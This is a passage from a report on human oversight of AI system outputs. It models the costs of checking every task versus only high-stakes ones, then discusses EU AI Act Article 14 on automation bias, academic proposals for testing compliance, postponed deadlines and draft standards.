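|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 15 | $7,635 | $0 | $7,635 |
| Check on every task | 8 | $4,072 | $333 | $4,405 |
| Check on high-stakes tasks only | 14.3 | $4,135 | $33 | $4,168 |

Checking only the high-stakes tasks costs the least. Checking the 900 low-stakes tasks as well would cost $300 in time and prevent only $63 of losses. A designer who counted errors without weighting them by harm would reject the high-stakes-only policy, because it lets through almost as many errors as no checking.

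The ranking depends on two assumptions that the trial has to test. One is that people keep reading the checks. If habituation cuts the catch rate from 60% to 35%, checking every task costs about $6,950, only slightly less than having no check. Staff who see a tenth as many checks may stay more attentive, but Yan's study of approval prompts found that showing fewer had no such benefit. Even if the catch rate for targeted checks also fell to 35%, they would cost about $6,670 in total, still less than checking every task.

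The other assumption is that the software can recognise high-stakes tasks. If it misses half of them, along with one of the two expensive errors, the total cost of targeted checks rises to about $5,900. Checking every task is then cheaper, as long as people still catch 60% of errors. With these figures, targeted checks have to cover about 93% of the expensive errors to cost less than checking every task. If the catch rate falls to 35% when every task is checked but stays at 60% for targeted checks, covering about 20% of the expensive errors is enough.

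The table also leaves out underreliance. Suppose staff wrongly reject 2% of the correct outputs they check, and redoing each one takes five minutes. This adds about $98 to the cost of checking everything and $10 to the cost of targeted checks. The difference is small here, but it would matter if a wrongly rejected output delayed a patient's treatment.

Measuring the catch rate on many planted errors and multiplying the share missed by the expected losses is safer than adding up the losses that occur during a small trial. With only two expensive errors per 1,000 tasks, there is about a 10% chance that a group with no check will catch more of them than a group with a check as effective as this one.

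### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. It wouldn't usually cover a general chatbot that a parent asks about medicine. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, known in the article as *automation bias*.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier write that, to their knowledge, this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that companies will treat it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. But people can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong answer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the article requires oversight to be effective, companies should have to assess whether their measures work. This reading is reasonable,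 but the article doesn't specify a test or a minimum share of errors that users must catch.

The article also puts the duty on the *provider*, the company that develops the system, but the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, controls many of the causes of automation bias. Even a clear warning won't help if the deployer gives its staff so many cases that nobody has time to read it. A trial in the provider's laboratory therefore can't show that oversight works in a busy office. Another part of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

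Automation bias is hard to prove after an accident, because an overseer who accepted one AI error might have made the same mistake without AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as decisions made too quickly. A test with planted errors would give those experts better evidence, because it records many decisions whose right answers are known.

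However, planted errors can't settle disagreements about decisions that have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%, but the employer may still judge the selection fair.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may try to comply by encouraging overseers to reject too many outputs. The extra mistakes would hurt the deployer and could deny people loans or jobs that the AI had rightly recommended. Providers that did this would score well on a compliance test that measured only overreliance.

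#### Checklists or trials

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether a company complies. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that there is a stop button and that staff have had training. In an empirical test, staff would oversee the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the staff noticed bad outputs and overrode them correctly.

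The checklist takes few resources, but a company could pass it even if its staff never caught an error. The empirical test measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs expert researchers, and its results may not apply to another workplace or a later version of the system. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by requiring a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a clear checklist result can still be wrong about how well people catch errors, so it would make more sense to require tests where an error would do the most harm.

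#### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Systems on the market by those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

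The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Companies use such standards to work out what a general word like "effective" means in practice. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published practical recommendations in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025).

No finished European standard for the Act yet requires evidence that human oversight works. The closest is a draft, EN 18229-3, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the German standards body published in August and opened to public comment until 7 October. An international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), offers guidance on human control and monitoring for all types of organisation.

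The European draft covers requirements and guidance, with one clause on awareness of automation bias and another headed "Testing for automation bias". The separate clause suggests that its drafters see testing as more than telling people about the bias. But we can't tell from the heading alone whether a company must test real overseers, whether the test must include errors without warnings, or how many errors people must catch.
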